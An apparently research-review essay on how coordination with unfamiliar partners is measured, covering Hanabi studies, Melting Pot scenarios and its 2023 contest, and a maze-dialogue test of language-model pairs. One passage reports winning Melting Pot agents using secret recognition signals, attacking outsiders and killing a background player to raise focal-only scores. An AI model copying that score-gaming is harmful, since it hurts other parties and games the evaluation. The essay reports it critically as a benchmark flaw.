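In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two AI agents and a group of human experts played Hanabi with a range of unfamiliar people. To keep participants from recognising the agents, all players had random usernames, and the agents waited longer before difficult moves. Overall, both agents outscored the experts, each of whom had played for more than 500 hours.

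The ranking depended on the partner, however. The agents tended to do better with non-experts, while experts had a clear lead with other experts. The groups were small, so the size of these differences is uncertain. Still, a test with more experts could have reversed the overall result. Many advanced players also prefer to play with people they know, so skill at Hanabi does not necessarily include skill with strangers.

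A human study can measure adaptation only if each person plays enough games with the same agent. Hu and colleagues' volunteers played a single game with the self-play agent, so that game tested only a first meeting. CooT's participants played eight rounds with each agent, which leaves some time to adapt, but with artificial partners CooT's returns had taken about twice as many rounds to level off.

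People do not always prefer the agent with the higher score. Wang and colleagues report that people's rankings in the ZSC-Eval experiment broadly matched the scores. In the CooT study, the same agent came first in both score and preference. But Jha and colleagues' participants preferred CEC to E3T, which scored higher.

### Melting Pot

Most of these tests involve two players with a shared reward. Melting Pot, a test suite from DeepMind, covers larger groups whose interests may conflict. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 50 environments and over 250 test scenarios.

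They call an environment a substrate. It includes the map, the objects and the rules, and designers can train in it as much as they like. A scenario adds a background population of agents that the learners have not met. The agents under test form the focal population. If $m$ of the players are focal, the score is their average return,

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} R_i ,$$

which leaves out the background players' returns. In resident mode, focal players are in the majority and have to cope with a few newcomers. In visitor mode they are the minority. Some visitor scenarios test whether an agent can observe the majority's conventions and follow them without further training.

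The 2023 Melting Pot contest used four substrates with seven to sixteen players. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the organisers ranked them on 51 others (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024, *Melting Pot Contest*). In one public scenario, the learner visits a population that plants only green berries. In another, it meets players who cooperate until someone defects against them once, then defect for the rest of the game. Eight of the 23 teams in the final did better than the best earlier baseline.

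### Did the winners adapt?

The winning entry involved no learning. Its designer wrote rules by hand for each substrate and improved them by watching the results. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes these rules in detail. In the berry game, where berries ripen faster if most are the same colour, the agents turned the nearest non-red berries red, whatever the other players were planting. A second version preferred green. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents collected the resource for defecting whenever they could see it.

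Some rules did respond to the other players. In Clean Up, where players need a clean river to grow apples, two agents cleaned the river but stopped if they had recently seen enough others in the water. Another rule-based entry, from the team monkey_king, cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma until others had repeatedly defected against it. These agents changed their behaviour during play, as a hand-written search rule does in the lever game. But their designers had decided in advance what the agents would watch for and how they would respond, so the success of these rules is not evidence of learned adaptation.

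The winning agents also used private conventions to recognise each other. In Clean Up they lined up along a wall at the start, and in a game about territory they fired a harmless beam when they first met. They attacked players who did not return the signal. In one video from the contest, two focal agents kill the only background player and share the territory.

Such behaviour raised scores because only the focal players' returns counted. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high scores often left the background players badly off, and that the top two teams excelled in a few substrates but did very poorly in others. They recommend ranking teams on each substrate separately and also measuring the other players' welfare, which Agapiou and colleagues had already proposed as a supplementary measure.

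A later analysis tried to separate cooperative skill from general competence. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, used labels for what each scenario demands, such as reciprocity or following conventions. They kept seven demands that went with lower scores and modelled an entry's expected score in scenario $i$ as

$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \lambda_{ij}, \qquad \lambda_{ij} = \begin{cases} \theta_j & \text{if the scenario has demand } j, \\ \rho & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

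Here $\theta_j$ is the entry's ability to meet demand $j$, and $\rho$ is how well it does when a demand is absent. High-scoring entries had high $\rho$, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues conclude that leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in situations that didn't require cooperation.

This fits what the winning rules did, but the estimates are rough. Tešić and colleagues describe $\rho$ as the chance of success when there are no demands, but in their formula that chance is $\rho^7$, so a value of 0.9 means an expected score of only 0.48. The model also does not account for which substrate a scenario uses, so apparent skill at following conventions may partly be skill in the games where that label occurs.

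Scores showed no trend over the 80 episodes of each scenario. But the contest drew new players for every episode, so the lack of a trend does not show that the agents failed to learn about their partners over time. The contest tested how well agents do with unfamiliar partners and no practice period, as did the 2024 Concordia contest for language-model agents, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025).

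### Language models that have never met

Language-model agents can in principle settle on a convention by discussing it. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on a task that requires this. Two agents each receive a map of the same 6 × 6 maze with about half of the squares hidden, and the two maps together show every square. The agents have to agree on every move, but nobody tells them how to describe positions or who should lead. If the shortest path has length $a$ and the agents end up $b$ steps from the goal, they score $(a - b)/a$, so stopping two steps short on an eight-step path earns 0.75.

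Davidson and colleagues first gave each model the whole maze, then both partial maps, to check that it could solve the task alone. About half of the models were nearly perfect with the whole maze, and about a third did significantly worse with two partial maps. They then paired each model with a copy of itself for 100 dialogues of up to 50 turns. Almost all models did worse than they had alone, and performance often dropped most for small models distilled from larger ones.

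One dialogue between two copies of Grok 3 shows how this can happen. The first agent gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. The mistake was not immediately obvious because the start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which read the same in either order. The two agents had identical weights but did not settle on the same convention, because the model was familiar with both conventions.

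Davidson and colleagues ran at least 50 dialogues for each pair of different models and found that the result depended strongly on which model spoke first. A strong model such as o3 opened by defining a coordinate system, stating its starting position and asking for the missing squares. GPT-4.1 mini explained its symbols but did not propose a way to name positions. Letting a stronger model write the first few messages before a weaker one took over closed much of the gap.

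*The Collaboration Gap* tests how agents work together when they first meet. They can correct misunderstandings within a dialogue, but every dialogue starts afresh, so the experiment does not show whether a pair would do better on its tenth maze than on its first. Keeping the transcript from one maze to the next would measure this, with transcripts from other partners as a control. The CooT and ICRL4AHT experiments measured repeated contact, but they used networks trained for particular games. The models in *The Collaboration Gap* are from 2025, and newer ones may solve the mazes better, although Hayler and colleagues found in 2026 that more recent models still disagreed about what a simple light meant.

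### Unknown partners and public tests

Researchers have not agreed on a distribution of the partners an agent will meet after deployment. ZSC-Eval assumes that reward functions can describe them, the Hanabi proxies represent people whose games happened to be recorded, and Melting Pot's background players reflect the social situations its designers thought of. Each choice is reasonable, but none is based on a count of future partners. The population may also change after deployment, as people get used to the agent and other developers build agents to work with it or exploit it. Separate scores for each kind of partner at least let readers apply their own weights.

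A fixed set of test partners creates another problem, because designers can train for it. In the Melting Pot contest, one team tried training with the bots from the public scenarios, but stopped because it helped little and slowed training. The organisers kept the 51 final scenarios secret but used 12 of them in a ten-day practice round, where teams saw their scores and could revise their entries, so almost a quarter of the final test was not entirely new. Trivedi and colleagues also suspect that the remaining scenarios were too similar to the public ones.

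Keeping the partners on a server, as Dizdarević and colleagues do, prevents designers from training with them directly. But designers learn something about the partners from every score the server returns, and a team that tests many versions and keeps the best one is selecting for those particular partners. Adaptation regret is also harder to measure, because outside researchers cannot train a best response to a partner they are not allowed to practise with. The organisers would have to train the best responses themselves and publish the reference scores.
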